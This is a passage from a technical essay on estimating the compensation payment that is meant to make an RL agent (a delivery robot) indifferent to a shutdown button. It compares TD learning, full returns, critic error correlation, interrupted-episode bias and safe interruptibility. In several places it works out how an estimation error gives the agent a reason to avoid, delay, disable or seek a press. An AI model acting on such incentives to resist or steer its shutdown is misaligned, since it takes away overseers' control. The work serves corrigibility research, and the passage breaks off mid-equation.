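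The proof pairs two hypothetical robots, one starting in each state, with their random draws correlated in whatever way makes them meet soonest. Each value depends only on what its own robot does on average, so the pairing changes neither value. If both starting states lead to the same five successors with equal probability, robots with independent draws would land on the same successor one time in five, but robots that share one draw always would, so the crossing time is one step.

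Each TD estimate is the sum of the rewards the critic predicts before the meeting and the value it assigns to the meeting state. The bound holds because that value is the same in both estimates, so subtracting one from the other removes it, along with any error in it, and leaves only errors from before the meeting. Full returns don't cancel this way because the two sets of episodes had different random outcomes after the meeting.

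For a large log and a task without repeated states, this reasoning limits the variance of the estimated difference to

$$\frac{2H\sigma^2_{\max}}{m},$$

where $H$ is the crossing time, $\sigma^2_{\max}$ is the largest variance that any one step contributes, and $m$ is the number of visits to whichever starting state has fewer. When every step is equally noisy and both states have $m$ visits, full returns have the same expression with the number of steps to the end in place of $H$.

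Cheikhi and Russo tested the theory on chains arranged in layers of five states, where each step leads to the next layer. Each data set contained 2,000 trajectories, and they repeated the experiment 10,000 times. TD's errors in estimating values were about 5 times smaller than those of full returns. Its errors in estimating differences between values were up to 100 times smaller when the chain was 120 steps long.

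A simple case shows where such numbers come from. Suppose every state leads to all five states of the next layer with equal probability, and all rewards have the same mean and variance. Each state then shares the data from later layers with four others, so its coefficient is $(1 + 119/5)/120$, about 0.21, and TD's mean squared error is 4.8 times smaller than that of full returns. For the difference between two states' values, only the first step contributes to TD's error, while all 120 steps contribute to the error of full returns, so the theory predicts a ratio of 120. Cheikhi and Russo found no advantage for TD in chains whose trajectories met only at the end.

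This is the most direct evidence available on estimating the gap, because it measures errors in value differences rather than task scores. It comes from small simulated chains and a critic that could represent every value exactly.

### A pause and a permanent shutdown

In the pause version, the continuing robot reaches the state with nine steps left after one step and the pressed robot reaches it after two, so the crossing time is 2. Write $\bar r$ for the average first route reward, $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ for the average parking rewards, and $\hat V_9$ for the estimate they share. The estimated gap is

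$$(\bar r + \hat V_9) - (\bar p_1 + \bar p_2 + \hat V_9) = \bar r - \bar p_1 - \bar p_2.$$

The nine remaining route steps have dropped out, leaving one route reward, averaged over 1,000 episodes, and two parking rewards, averaged over 20 episodes. Under permanent shutdown, the branches reach the same state only when both have ended, after ten steps, so nothing drops out.

| Version | Method | Variance of the estimated gap | Standard error |
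|---|---|---|---|
| Pause (gap 2) | Full returns | 40/1,000 + 36.5/20 = 1.865 | 1.37 |
| Pause (gap 2) | TD | 4/1,000 + 0.5/20 = 0.029 | 0.17 |
| Permanent shutdown (gap 11) | Full returns | 40/1,000 + 0.5/20 = 0.065 | 0.25 |
| Permanent shutdown (gap 11) | TD | 40/1,000 + 0.5/20 = 0.065 | 0.25 |

The general bound is loose here. It puts the variance in the pause version at no more than 0.8, because it is calculated as if every step were as noisy as the route and as rare in the log as parking.

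For the pause, most of the improvement comes from pooling and the rest from cancellation. Both of TD's values contain the error in $\hat V_9$, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other, so the standard error of the gap is 0.17. It would be 0.32 if the errors in the two values were independent. Full returns couldn't match 0.17 with any number of extra pressed episodes, because the 1,000 continuing returns alone leave a standard error of 0.2. The shortfall of 1.2 that makes the detour worthwhile is less than one standard error away with full returns and seven away with TD.

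Longer targets lose some of this benefit. Each route reward that the shutdown target takes from the pressed episodes, instead of from the shared estimate, adds 4/20 = 0.2 to the variance. With three-step returns, the shutdown target contains one such reward, and the standard error of the gap rises from 0.17 to 0.48. The earlier comparison with a fixed critic could not show this disadvantage of long returns. A designer who knew exactly where the branches rejoin could get the same 0.17 without a critic by cutting both returns off there and subtracting.

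When shutdown is permanent, nothing cancels between the two branches, but TD can still pool data within the continuing branch. The pooling coefficient therefore still matters for the continuation value. Suppose the 1,000 continuing episodes had begun at five depots, with 200 at each, and the routes merged after the first step. The designers want to estimate the gap at one depot, where all 20 presses happened. Using full returns from that depot would give a variance of 40/200 + 0.5/20 and a standard error of 0.47. TD would pool the nine shared steps across all 1,000 episodes, giving a variance of 4/200 + 36/1,000 + 0.5/20 and a standard error of 0.28.

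### A critic that keeps learning

These calculations assume a critic that has converged on a fixed log. Many agents instead learn from a stream of new experience, so their estimates keep changing. Pan and Schölkopf (2026), in *On the Variance of Temporal Difference Learning and its Reduction*, analysed this situation using Kearns and Singh's phased setting, in which every state gets a fresh batch of trajectories in each phase. They point out that bootstrapping does more than trade variance for bias, since even a critic that started with correct values would become noisy after its first update, and that noise would feed into later targets.

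They prove that TD's variance still ends up no larger than that of full returns, however many observed rewards each target includes. They also compare many updates with short targets against one update with a long target, using the same number of samples and the same starting values. The short targets never have higher variance.

TD gains nothing in their setting when all the trajectories from a state reach the same later state, because averaging copies of one estimate doesn't reduce its noise. This happens on the robot's route, where each step leads to a single next state. The cancellation between branches can also disappear. The continuation estimate uses the value of the nine-step state from one phase ago, while the shutdown estimate uses the value from two phases ago because its branch has an extra step. On this route the two versions come from separate data, so their errors are independent.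 With equal batches for every state, TD's estimate of the gap would be exactly as noisy as the estimate from full returns.

A small learning rate keeps successive versions of an estimate similar, which restores part of the benefit. But presses are so rare that the shutdown estimate still lags behind the rest of the critic. At a constant learning rate of 0.1 and with the log's mix of episodes, the standard error of the pause gap would stay around 0.9 over a long run, compared with 2.0 for full returns at the same rate. To approach 0.17, the designers would have to lower the learning rate over time or solve for the settled values from stored data before using them in a payment.

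### States that record the press

The results so far depend on treating the route after a pause as the same route. Suppose the robot's state includes a flag that turns on when the button is pressed and stays on until the end of the episode. The robot drives the same streets for the same rewards, but a critic with one value per state now learns separate values for "nine steps left, pressed" and "nine steps left, not pressed". Because the branches share no states before the end, only the 20 pressed episodes provide data on the flagged route. TD's standard error for the gap rises from 0.17 to 1.37, the same as for full returns.

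Cheikhi and Russo make the general point: the more of the past a state description carries, the fewer trajectories share a state. If the state were the entire history, no two different histories would ever meet again, and TD would have nothing to pool. (A neural network might still give the flagged and unflagged states similar values, depending on what it can represent.)

A clock in the state can accidentally act as a flag for the press. The paused robot reaches the nine-step state one step later than a continuing robot. If the state includes the time since the episode began, and only a press can delay the robot, no state after the pause matches a state from a continuing episode. Replacing the clock with the number of steps left restores the pooling. If the robot needs a flag to know that it should park, designers can switch the flag off when the robot rejoins the route.

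Removing a record is harmless only if the record doesn't help to predict future rewards. Suppose a paused robot averages 0.9 per step on the rest of its route, because it has fallen behind and meets more traffic. The true gap is then 2.9, but a critic without the flag still estimates it at about 2. The compensation is 0.9 too low on average, however large the log. With 20 pressed episodes, leaving the flag out still gives a lower mean squared error (0.84 against 1.87), but from 47 pressed episodes onward, keeping it is more accurate.

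Researchers who train language-model agents face the same choice when they compare actions taken at the same point in different episodes. Environment states, such as the pages of a simulated shop, often recur across episodes of one task, so *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) groups identical states and compares the actions the agent took in them. *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) objects that agents on the same page may have different histories in memory, in which case their prompts differ and the comparison may be biased. It instead forms several nested groups according to how much recent history the steps share, and weights the results.

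*Back to the Definition* (2026) treats the whole text so far as the state. From the second step on, two responses may be in different states, so using the rewards of one as a baseline for the other introduces a systematic bias. Sampling new continuations from the same text, much as Kazemnejad and colleagues did, avoids this bias. If an agent of this type receives a stop request, the request stays in its text as a permanent flag.

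Two paths also rarely reach exactly the same state when agents see the world through cameras or other rich sensors. In *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) compare an ant crawling on a sheet of paper, whose path often crosses itself, with a fly in an empty room, whose path almost never does. They trained agents to carry boxes around a grid, then tested them on combinations of start and goal that were absent from training. Even on a five-by-five grid, eight boxes can be arranged in more than a million ways.

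Bortkiewicz and colleagues found that critics trained on full returns could also combine pieces of experience from separate trajectories. Critics trained with TD did slightly better, but network size made a much larger difference than the training method. For a robot with a camera, this suggests that combining experience depends largely on whether the network gives similar views similar values. The results don't show how accurately a critic would estimate the gap between shutdown and continuation values, because the study measured task success in an environment without random transitions.

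### Shared states under two reward functions

Even when the branches return to the same physical state, that state has the same value in both only if the same rewards and behaviour follow. A press can break this condition by changing the reward function or the policy. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's concert example, a customer who already has a wristband brings no further reward under the function for sorting people, but can bring a reward of 1 under the function for selling drinks. A critic that stored one value for this customer would be wrong under at least one of the two functions.

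Suppose that after a pause, the shutdown reward function gives the robot 0.5 for each route step instead of 1. The nine remaining steps are then worth 9 to a continuing robot and 4.5 to a pressed one, so the shutdown value is 3.5 and the true gap is 6.5. A critic that shares one estimate between the branches settles at about 8.9 for the nine-step state, because it averages over 1,000 continuing episodes and only 20 pressed ones. The shared estimate cancels as before, leaving an estimated gap of 2 with a small standard error. The compensation is therefore 4.5 too low, more than enough to make the detour worthwhile. Collecting more data would make the designers more confident in this estimate without correcting it.

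The critic therefore needs separate values for the two reward functions, which ends the cancellation. If the designers wrote the shutdown reward function themselves, they can still apply it to the route steps in the 1,000 continuing episodes and train the shutdown value on those as well. This works only if a press doesn't change the robot's policy on the route, because otherwise the continuing episodes don't show how it drives after a press.

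Even if the reward function never changes, the two branches may not be able to share value estimates. Armstrong and O'Rourke define rewards on complete histories because some indifference methods need rewards that depend on earlier events. Under such a reward, two histories that end in the same physical state can lead to different later rewards, so the critic has to distinguish them. Rewards that depend only on the current state are a special case in which the critic can safely give both histories the same value.

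A temporary takeover can meet all these requirements. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong model an interruption as a different policy that the operator temporarily imposes on the agent. They leave its observations and reward function unchanged, so the agent seems to have chosen the actions itself. Afterwards it carries on with its task. One of their examples is a warehouse robot that earns 1 for fetching a box from outside. When it rains, a human shuts the robot down and carries it inside, and it earns nothing for the trip. Either way, the robot is inside at the next step with the same work ahead of it. The shutdown and continuation values therefore differ only by the lost reward of 1, because any error in the critic's estimate of the value of being inside affects both equally.

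Even this example assumes that the agent's state includes only its current situation, not its history. Orseau and Armstrong also consider agents that act on their whole history, and note that an interruption changes that history, which may change how the agent learns and behaves later. For those agents, the two branches never reach the same state. They also never do so after a permanent shutdown. If an interruption gives the agent a new goal, the branches can reach the same physical state, but its value differs between them. Pooling between branches is therefore most useful for pauses, short takeovers and forced detours, after which the agent resumes the same job with the same rewards and policy, and its state contains no record of the interruption.

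## Whether the critic's errors cancel in the subtraction

If shutdown is permanent, the shutdown and continuation branches share no state until both have ended, so a critic that stores a separate value for each state has no shared error to cancel. A neural network computes all its values with the same weights, so its errors in the two branches may still be similar and cancel.

Suppose the designers train the critic many times, each time on fresh data and from a new random starting point. Across these runs, its errors about $V_N$ and $V_S$ have standard deviations $\sigma_N$ and $\sigma_S$ and a correlation $\rho$. The correlation is 1 if the errors always rise and fall together and −1 if they always move in opposite directions. The variance of the compensation error is

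$$\sigma_N^2 + \sigma_S^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_N\sigma_S.$$

The table gives its square root, the typical size of the error in the gap.

| Correlation | Both errors typically 3 | Continuation error 3, shutdown error 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.34 | 2.14 |
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 2.65 |
| 0 | 4.24 | 3.16 |
| −0.5 | 5.20 | 3.61 |
| ($V_S$ known exactly) | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The compensation is sometimes low enough to make the robot's detour worthwhile. If both errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a typical size of 3, this happens in about 19% of runs when the errors have a correlation of 0.9 and in about 39% when they are uncorrelated.

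The formula leaves out any error that recurs in every run. If the critic's average errors in the two values are $b_N$ and $b_S$, they add $(b_N - b_S)^2$ to the mean squared error of the difference, so they cancel only if they are equal.

### When an exact shutdown value makes the payment worse

The designers of a permanent shutdown may not need a critic for $V_S$ at all. They know what the parking routine yields on average, so they could write −1 into the payment formula. The variance of the compensation error would then be $\sigma_N^2$. The critic's own estimate of $V_S$ does better than the exact number if $\sigma_S^2 < 2\rho\,\sigma_N\sigma_S$, which means

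$$\rho > \frac{\sigma_S}{2\sigma_N}.$$

If the critic's errors on the two branches have equal variance, subtracting its two estimates is more accurate than replacing one of them with the true value only when the correlation between the errors exceeds one half. For example, suppose a critic overrates both branches by 3, valuing continuing at 13 and shutting down at 2. The errors cancel, so the payment of 11 is correct. Replacing the 2 with the true value of −1 raises the payment to 14, which is 3 too high.

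A smaller shutdown error lowers the correlation needed for the learned shutdown value to give a more accurate gap than the exact one, but it also cancels less of the continuation error. With a continuation error of 3, a shutdown error of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, using the learned shutdown value reduces the gap's error only from 3 to 2.14. If the shutdown error is more than twice the continuation error, the exact shutdown value always gives a more accurate gap.

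Designers who use the exact value to compute the payment must also use it wherever the agent evaluates a press. One-step values were neutral only because the same $\hat V_S$ appeared in both the payment and the value of parking. If the payment is 14 and the critic still values parking at 2, the agent values a press at 14 + 2 = 16 and continuing at 13, so even an agent that trusts its critic would seek the button.

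### Where the correlation comes from

Shared features are the most direct source of correlation between the two errors. Suppose that in a linear critic the start of the route and the start of parking each have nine active features, eight of them in common, and each weight has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The error in each value then has a standard deviation of 3, and the two errors have a correlation of 8/9. The eight common weights drop out of the difference, so its error has a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. If the states had no features in common, it would be 4.24. A feature that is positive in one state and negative in the other pushes the errors in opposite directions.

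Weight errors are rarely independent in real training. Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* that in a deep Q-network, which outputs one value per action, correcting one action's value also moves the others through the features they share. Because presses are so rare in the robot's log, updates about continuing will often move the shutdown estimate too. That helps if both estimates need to move the same way. But if both start at zero, the continuation value has to rise to 10 while the shutdown value has to fall to −1, so each correction to the continuation value adds to the error in the shutdown value.

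*Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning* (2026) splits the error in an action's value into an offset shared by all actions and a remainder specific to that action. Reducing the shared error does not guarantee a better ranking of actions, because the offset cancels when actions are compared. Nagarajan and colleagues build a common component into the network by adding a layer that combines each action's own output with a multiple of the average output. In most of 57 Atari games, the layer increased the difference between the values of the best two actions, relative to the values themselves. They suggest that the network no longer has to use most of its capacity to represent the level common to all actions, which can be much larger than the differences between them. In an earlier experiment they cite, an agent playing Seaquest had an average value of 15 and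 an average difference of 0.04 between its best two actions.

Dayan and Singh, in *Improving Policies without Measuring Merits*, made a similar point about mazes in which every move costs 1. Values there range up to the longest distance to the goal, but one move is better than another by only a step or two. The robot's pause fits this pattern, with values of 10 and 8, but permanent shutdown doesn't. Its values are 10 and −1, which a large common level would describe poorly, and they would be further apart on a longer route.

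Bootstrapping also makes errors similar to each other, mainly along a single path. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) compares a critic whose values are always 1 too high with one whose values are randomly 1 too high or too low. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first misses its one-step targets by only 0.01 and the second by about 1. Training on one-step targets therefore does little to correct errors that neighbouring states share. Critics trained this way had clusters of neighbouring states with errors of similar size and sign along a 1,000-step trajectory of a simulated running robot.

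Fujimoto and colleagues treat this as a defect, because it keeps inaccurate values from showing up in the training loss. It would help the shutdown payment if the clusters extended across both branches. But these neighbours follow one another in time, whereas the start of parking and the start of the route are alternatives. Bootstrapping links them only if they lead to the same later states.

Many systems keep a delayed copy of the critic, known as a target network, which can also produce correlated errors. If both branches bootstrap from this copy, its errors enter both targets and can cancel in the subtraction. Designers can accidentally lose this benefit by mixing versions of the critic. Suppose they take $\hat V_N$ from the current critic and $\hat V_S$ from the delayed copy, and every estimate has risen by 1 since the copy was made. The payment is then 1 higher than if both estimates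 had come from the same version.

Errors also persist from one version of a critic to the next, because training usually starts from the previous network and reuses much of the same data. *StaQ* (2025) measured this in small environments where exact values were available, and found that later in training, a weighted average of recent critics' errors was smaller than the latest critic's error. Averaging the payment over several recent critics might therefore remove some of its error, but not the part they all share.

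### One constant for the button

A critic that is too simple can only reduce its error on one branch by increasing it on the other. Suppose the robot's critic knows how many route steps are left and whether somebody has pressed the button, but the button enters only as an added constant:

$$\hat V = f(k) + c \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{pressed}].$$

Here $k$ is the number of steps left, $f$ can be any function of $k$, and $c$ is a constant. The estimated gap is therefore $-c$ wherever the robot is. Under permanent shutdown, the true gap is $k + 1$, because the robot earns $k$ by continuing and −1 by parking.

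When each of the ten positions has as many pressed examples as continuing ones, the best fit sets the estimated gap to 6.5, the average of the true gaps from 2 to 11, and splits the remaining error equally between the branches.

| Steps left | Continuation value (true) | Shutdown value (true) | Compensation | True gap | Compensation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.75 (10) | 1.25 (−1) | 6.5 | 11 | −4.5 |
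| 6 | 5.75 (6) | −0.75 (−1) | 6.5 | 7 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 5.25 (5) | −1.25 (−1) | 6.5 | 6 | +0.5 |
| 1 | 3.25 (1) | −3.25 (−1) | 6.5 | 2 | +4.5 |

At every position, the two errors are the same size and have opposite signs, so subtracting one estimate from the other doubles the error. An actor that learns from observed returns gains by avoiding the button at the start and by being stopped at the last step. A press at the start leaves it with −1 + 6.5 = 5.5 instead of 10. If it can delay the press until one step remains, it will have earned 9 by then and will finish with 14.5. It would give up almost 9 in reward to delay the press.

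More data doesn't change the compensation. Training on full returns doesn't either, because the critic in the table was already fitted to the true values. If continuing examples were fifty times as common at every position, the continuation values would be nearly right and almost all the error would be in the shutdown values, but the compensation would still be 6.5. Retraining from a new starting point would also give 6.5, so agreement between several critics wouldn't show that the compensation is correct.

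The earlier test of predictions against full returns can also miss this error if it averages over all positions, because the errors at different positions sum to zero. Sorting the episodes by position reveals it. If the twenty presses were spread evenly over the route, only two would fall at the start, but parking returns vary so little that an error of 4.5 there would still be about eight standard errors from zero.

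In the pause version, this critic would be exactly right. Wherever a pause happens, the robot loses one route reward and incurs two parking penalties, so the true gap is always 2. The critic can therefore pool the presses from every position to estimate one constant. Whether a simple critic helps or harms the payment depends on whether the gap varies between states.

A neural network with hidden layers can in principle learn how the effect of a press depends on the steps left. The nearest evidence on whether it needs help doing so comes from *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026), which trained one policy in several versions of a task at once. The usual shared critic has no input identifying the version, so it learns an average that underestimates high values and overestimates low ones. A critic whose input omitted the robot's button would likewise learn one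 value for both branches, about 9.8 with the log's mix of episodes, and the estimated gap would be zero.

In one experiment, the policy balanced a pole on a cart under gravity of either 10 or 50. Adding one learned constant for each gravity level, much like the constant for the button, recovered only part of the performance that the shared critic lost. A critic with shared features and a separate output for each level did better. On a walking task with 100 terrains, separate outputs raised the average return on new terrains from 90.7 to as much as 190.4. Making the shared critic five times larger didn't close the gap, and giving each terrain its own network made learning much slower.

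For the robot, these results favour shared features with one output for continuing and another for shutting down. This evidence is indirect, because Liu and colleagues judged the critics mainly by the policy's returns. They also warn that separate outputs can be less accurate when some versions of the task are rare, as presses are in the robot's log. In the pole experiment, the output for the harder level was very inaccurate at first and took time to catch up.

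### Better values and a worse difference

Weaver and Baxter (1999), in *Reinforcement Learning From State and Temporal Differences*, showed that a critic can even get the sign of a difference wrong. Their smallest example has two states, A and B. The first action leads to A with probability 0.8, the second leads to B with probability 0.8, and the only reward is 1 for staying in B. The best policy always takes the second action. Under that policy, with a discount factor of 0.5, A is worth 0.64 and B is worth 1.44.

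Their critic had a single weight $w$ and estimated A at $2w$ and B at $w$. TD(1), which learns from full returns, converges to the weight with the smallest squared error when each state counts in proportion to its visits. The agent is in A 20% of the time and in B 80%, so

$$w = \frac{0.2 \times 2 \times 0.64 + 0.8 \times 1.44}{0.2 \times 2^2 + 0.8 \times 1^2} = 0.88.$$

The critic estimates A's value at 1.76, which is 1.12 too high, and B's at 0.88, which is 0.56 too low. It therefore puts B 0.88 below A, when B is really 0.8 above A. If B stood for continuing and A for shutting down, the agent would lose 0.88 when stopped instead of gaining 0.8.

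Weaver and Baxter started the weight at −10, which put A at −20 and B at −10. Both values were far off, but they correctly ranked B above A. Training made both values much more accurate but reversed the ranking. The calculation already assumes unlimited data and no bootstrapping, so longer returns can't fix the problem. Weaver and Baxter chose the features to produce this failure, and a better critic can avoid it. Adding one constant term would let the critic fit both values exactly.

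They found the same reversal, again with λ = 1, for a simulated gymnast swinging from a bar. The critic was trained on a policy with a discounted reward of about 24.4, but it learned values that favoured the opposite policy, whose reward was about 0.4. This critic also had only one weight, on a feature that ranked states in the wrong order.

Weaver and Baxter's backgammon experiment is less contrived. A network with 209 inputs and no hidden layer learned by playing against itself. In about half the runs, its play improved, became noticeably worse and then recovered. To find out why, they took a network from the declining phase and trained a copy of it with λ = 0 on games that the copy only observed. They estimated the true values of 2,000 positions by playing each one out 200 times. The copy's share of wins against a standard opponent fell from 0.46 to 0.30. Its value error rose at first,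 then fell by half while its play continued to get worse.

The decline in self-play was temporary and smaller with a higher λ. A designer who stopped training during such a decline because the values were improving could still end up with a worse payment. Weaver and Baxter's remedy was to train the critic on the difference itself. Höftmann, Robine and Harmeling (2026) have since done this with neural networks in *Relative Value Learning*.

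### What trained networks get right

Nobody appears to have published the correlation between a critic's errors with a button press and its errors without one. Several recent studies have instead tested whether critics can rank alternatives that start from the same state.

In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well a critic ranks actions in ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks. At randomly chosen states, they tried several actions and estimated each one's chance of success from three continuations. The estimates differed for 195 pairs of actions, and the critic ranked 57% of these pairs correctly, only a little better than guessing. It was right 53% of the time when its two values were close together and 71% of the time in the quarter of pairs where they were furthest apart. In 12 pairs, one action succeeded in all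 three continuations and the other in none, and the critic ranked 11 of these correctly.

Three continuations give only a rough estimate of the true value, so some of the critic's apparent mistakes are probably noise in the reference. The critic's rankings also helped the agent choose actions. The agent succeeded 70.4% of the time when it tried out its candidate actions and kept the one whose result the critic valued most, compared with 56.9% when it took a majority vote among the candidates.

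The sizes of the differences are more worrying for a payment, which depends on how far apart the two values are as well as which is higher. The critic's two values typically differed by 0.008. The measured success rates in these pairs differed by at least a third, the smallest nonzero difference possible with three continuations. Noise exaggerates the measured differences, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the critic also understated the true ones. Weaver and Baxter's introduction gives an example with two states worth 10 and 5. A critic that values them at 15 and 0 would still choose correctly, but it would set a payment of 15 instead of 5.

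Other measurements suggest that the critic's errors shrink the difference. Kazemnejad and colleagues tested a critic on mathematical reasoning and found that it often rated hopeless partial solutions as good and promising ones as bad. *Start Classifying* (2026) found that a critic trained on squared error was overconfident about partial solutions that were likely to fail. Training the critic to predict a probability for each of many possible values, then taking the probability-weighted average, reduced its squared error on those solutions by more than half. If pressing the shutdown button leads to a low-value state, overrating such states makes the payment too small, which gives the agent a reason to avoid the button.

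Without a measured correlation, designers can assume the worst case. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) proves that a critic's expected ranking of two actions is right if their true chances of success differ by more than a margin set by the critic's error. If each of the robot's two values could be off by up to 3 in either direction, the compensation could be off by up to 6. Under permanent shutdown, the compensation would lie between 5 and 17, and so be positive. In the pause version, it would lie between −4 and 8, and the robot might have to pay for being stopped.

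## How button presses in the training data enter each estimate

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that operators press the button only at the start of the route, so a continuing episode always ran to its end. Real operators press whenever they see a need, so an episode that continues now may be stopped a few steps later. Its return then measures what the robot earns when nobody stops it now but someone may later, which is less than it would earn if nobody ever stopped it.

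Suppose there is a 5% chance of a press on each of the ten route steps, and the robot finishes the step before parking for good. Only $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, of ten-step returns contain no press. If presses bring no payment, the average return with $k$ steps left is

$$W_k = 1 + 0.95\,W_{k-1} + 0.05 \times (-1), \qquad W_0 = 0,$$

which gives $W_{10} = 7.6$ instead of 10. The gap then appears to be 8.6 instead of 11. A payment of 8.6 would leave the robot with 7.6 after a press. That makes it neutral about this one press if later presses stay unpaid, but it would gain 2.4 by disabling the button for the rest of the route.

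Later presses change the gap between the two values much less in the pause version. A paused robot can be paused again, so later presses lower both values, the continuation value to 9.1 and the shutdown value to 7.2. The gap is then 1.9 instead of 2.

A full return includes whatever people did until the episode ended, and an n-step return includes what they did for $n$ steps. A one-step target includes only one step of recorded behaviour, but button presses can still affect the estimate. If the critic uses the parking state as the next state after a press, repeated updates lead to the same 7.6. The advantage of one-step learning is that the designer has to correct only one transition per press.

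### Discarding, reweighting and cutting

The designer could discard every interrupted episode, reweight the episodes that survive, or cut each return at the press and use the critic's continuation value for the rest. The table compares these options when shutdown is permanent and presses come at random. Dividing the last column by the number of logged episodes gives the variance of the average.

| Treatment of interrupted episodes | Average estimate of $V_N$ | Variance per logged episode |
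|---|---|---|
| Leave them in | 7.6 | 44 |
| Discard them | 10 | 67 |
| Count them as zero, multiply the others by 1.67 | 10 | 134 |
| Cut at the press, with an exact critic | 10 | 32 |

Cutting returns short brings the critic's errors back into the estimate, although it looks like the best option. If every continuation value before the end of the route is 2 too high, the estimate at the start is about 0.7 too high, because 37% of returns now end in one of those values.

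The factor of 1.67 is 1 divided by the 60% chance of an unbroken run. Armstrong's *Off-policy Monte Carlo agents with variable behaviour policies* analyses two versions of this method, which is called importance sampling. Ordinary importance sampling divides the weighted total by the number of episodes, and weighted importance sampling divides it by the sum of the weights. When every survivor has the same weight, the weighted version is the average of the survivors. Reweighting becomes useful when presses are more common in some states than others, because survivors then over-represent the parts of the warehouse where presses are rare.

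Armstrong proves that both versions find the right values if the chance of interruption stays below some fixed limit under 1, or rises towards 1 slowly enough. If it rises too fast, both can fail even though every possible episode keeps occurring, because the rare uninterrupted episodes get very large weights. The variance can also be infinite. In one of his examples, where an agent goes round a loop, this happens when the chance of another lap is at least as high as the chance of finishing a lap uninterrupted. A robot with a 96% chance of another lap and a 5% chance of a press on each lap would meet that condition, because it would finish a lap uninterrupted only 95% of the time. Even on a fixed route of 100 steps, with a 5% chance of a press at each step, only 0.6% of episodes would finish uninterrupted, and each would get a weight of about 170.

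All this assumes that a press doesn't depend on how the episode is going. Suppose instead that operators press after any step whose reward is in the lowest 5%. If rewards are normally distributed, the surviving episodes average about 12.2, so discarding the others makes the payment 2.2 too high and gives the robot a reason to seek a press. Weighting the surviving episodes by 1.67 doesn't help, because none of them contains a bad step. Cutting still works, because the target keeps the bad reward and replaces only what came after it.

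*Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* shows that deleting interrupted episodes from the training data can even reverse the agent's choice between two actions. In its example, ignoring discounting, the first action is worth 1/3 and the second 1/2. Only the first action can lead to a poor state where an operator always interrupts the agent. After the designer deletes the interrupted episodes, the first action appears to be worth 2/3, so the agent prefers it and is interrupted more often.

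One-step learning requires dropping only the interrupted steps, which would remove about 5% of the robot's transitions instead of 40% of its episodes. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) proves that dropping these steps is harmless if the chance of interruption depends only on the current state and action. If that chance also depends on the outcome, dropping steps creates the same bias as dropping episodes.

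"Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning" mainly studies agents that learn from one another's interruptions. In its example, Adam often interrupts his self-driving car by braking, but never when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, and Adam becomes afraid to brake. Removing the interrupted steps from the training data solves this only if every agent receives a signal when any of them has been interrupted.

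*Adaptive Trade-Offs in Off-Policy Learning* (2019) describes methods that learn about one policy from another's data as trading off the variance of each update, the bias of the final values and the speed at which old errors shrink. Reweighting increases variance, and leaving the presses in adds bias. Cutting makes old errors shrink more slowly because it shortens the targets, though the robot still observes eight of its ten rewards on average.

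### What the payment does to earlier values

Paying compensation at the press has almost the same effect as cutting. Treat the press as a transition from a route state to the start of parking, with the compensation as its reward. Its TD error is

$$(\hat V_N - \hat V_S) + \hat V_S - \hat V_N = 0.$$

For a one-step critic, the target for the step before the press ends in $\hat V_N$, just as it would if the designer had cut the target off there. If every later press brings the correct payment, not being stopped now is worth the same as never being stopped, and the value rises from 7.6 back to 10.

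Errors in the payments carry over into the values of earlier states. Suppose every payment stored in the log is 2 too low. About 40% of full returns from the start contain a payment, so the continuation value there is 0.8 too low. If the shutdown value is exact, recomputing the payments from the new values and retraining reduces the error to about 0.17. On a 100-step route, where nearly every episode contains a press, more than a third of the original error would remain after five such rounds.

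An error in the shutdown value is worse, because recomputing the payments doesn't remove it. Suppose the critic values parking at 0 instead of −1. This error makes the payment 1 too low. The full return after a press is the payment plus the true parking rewards, so it falls by 1 too. With a 5% chance of a press at each of ten steps, the continuation value settles at 9.5 instead of 10. The payment is then 1.5 too low, with 1 coming from the shutdown value and 0.5 from the continuation value.

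One-step targets avoid this extra error because $\hat V_S$ cancels, as it did in the consistency result for one-step values. With eligibility traces, part of the error remains because TD errors during parking also update the values of route states. The designer can prevent this by resetting the route's traces to zero at the press, after the last route step has used $\hat V_N$ as its next value.

### Safe interruptibility

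The best-known theory of interruptions in training data covers a simpler case, in which the operator temporarily overrides the agent's actions but does not change its rewards. Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions leave no lasting bias in what it learns. In the long run, its own policy must do as well as the best policy for a world with no more interruptions, starting from the state the interruptions left it in.

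Their proof that Q-learning has this property depends on its target,

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a').$$

Q-learning's target uses the highest estimated value among the actions available in the next state, so it doesn't depend on which action the operator made the agent take there. Sarsa's target uses the value of the action the agent took next, even if the operator imposed it.

Orseau and Armstrong show how interruptions can distort learned values in a task with a discount factor of 0.5. In the first state, a safe action earns 0.9 and keeps the agent there. A better action earns 1 and leads to a second state, where the agent can again earn 1 per step unless an interruption forces it to take an action that earns 0. Without interruptions, the better action is worth 2 and repeating the safe one is worth 1.8. If interruptions happen at least half the time, the better action is worth less than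 1.75. Sarsa learns this lower value and therefore keeps choosing the safe action. Their modified version, Safe Sarsa, learns the right values because it draws the next action in the target from the agent's own policy instead of using the one the operator imposed.

Q-learning loses its protection if it uses longer returns without correction. In the same task, a two-step target for the better action is

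$$1 + 0.5\,r_2 + 0.25\,\max_{a} Q(s_2, a).$$

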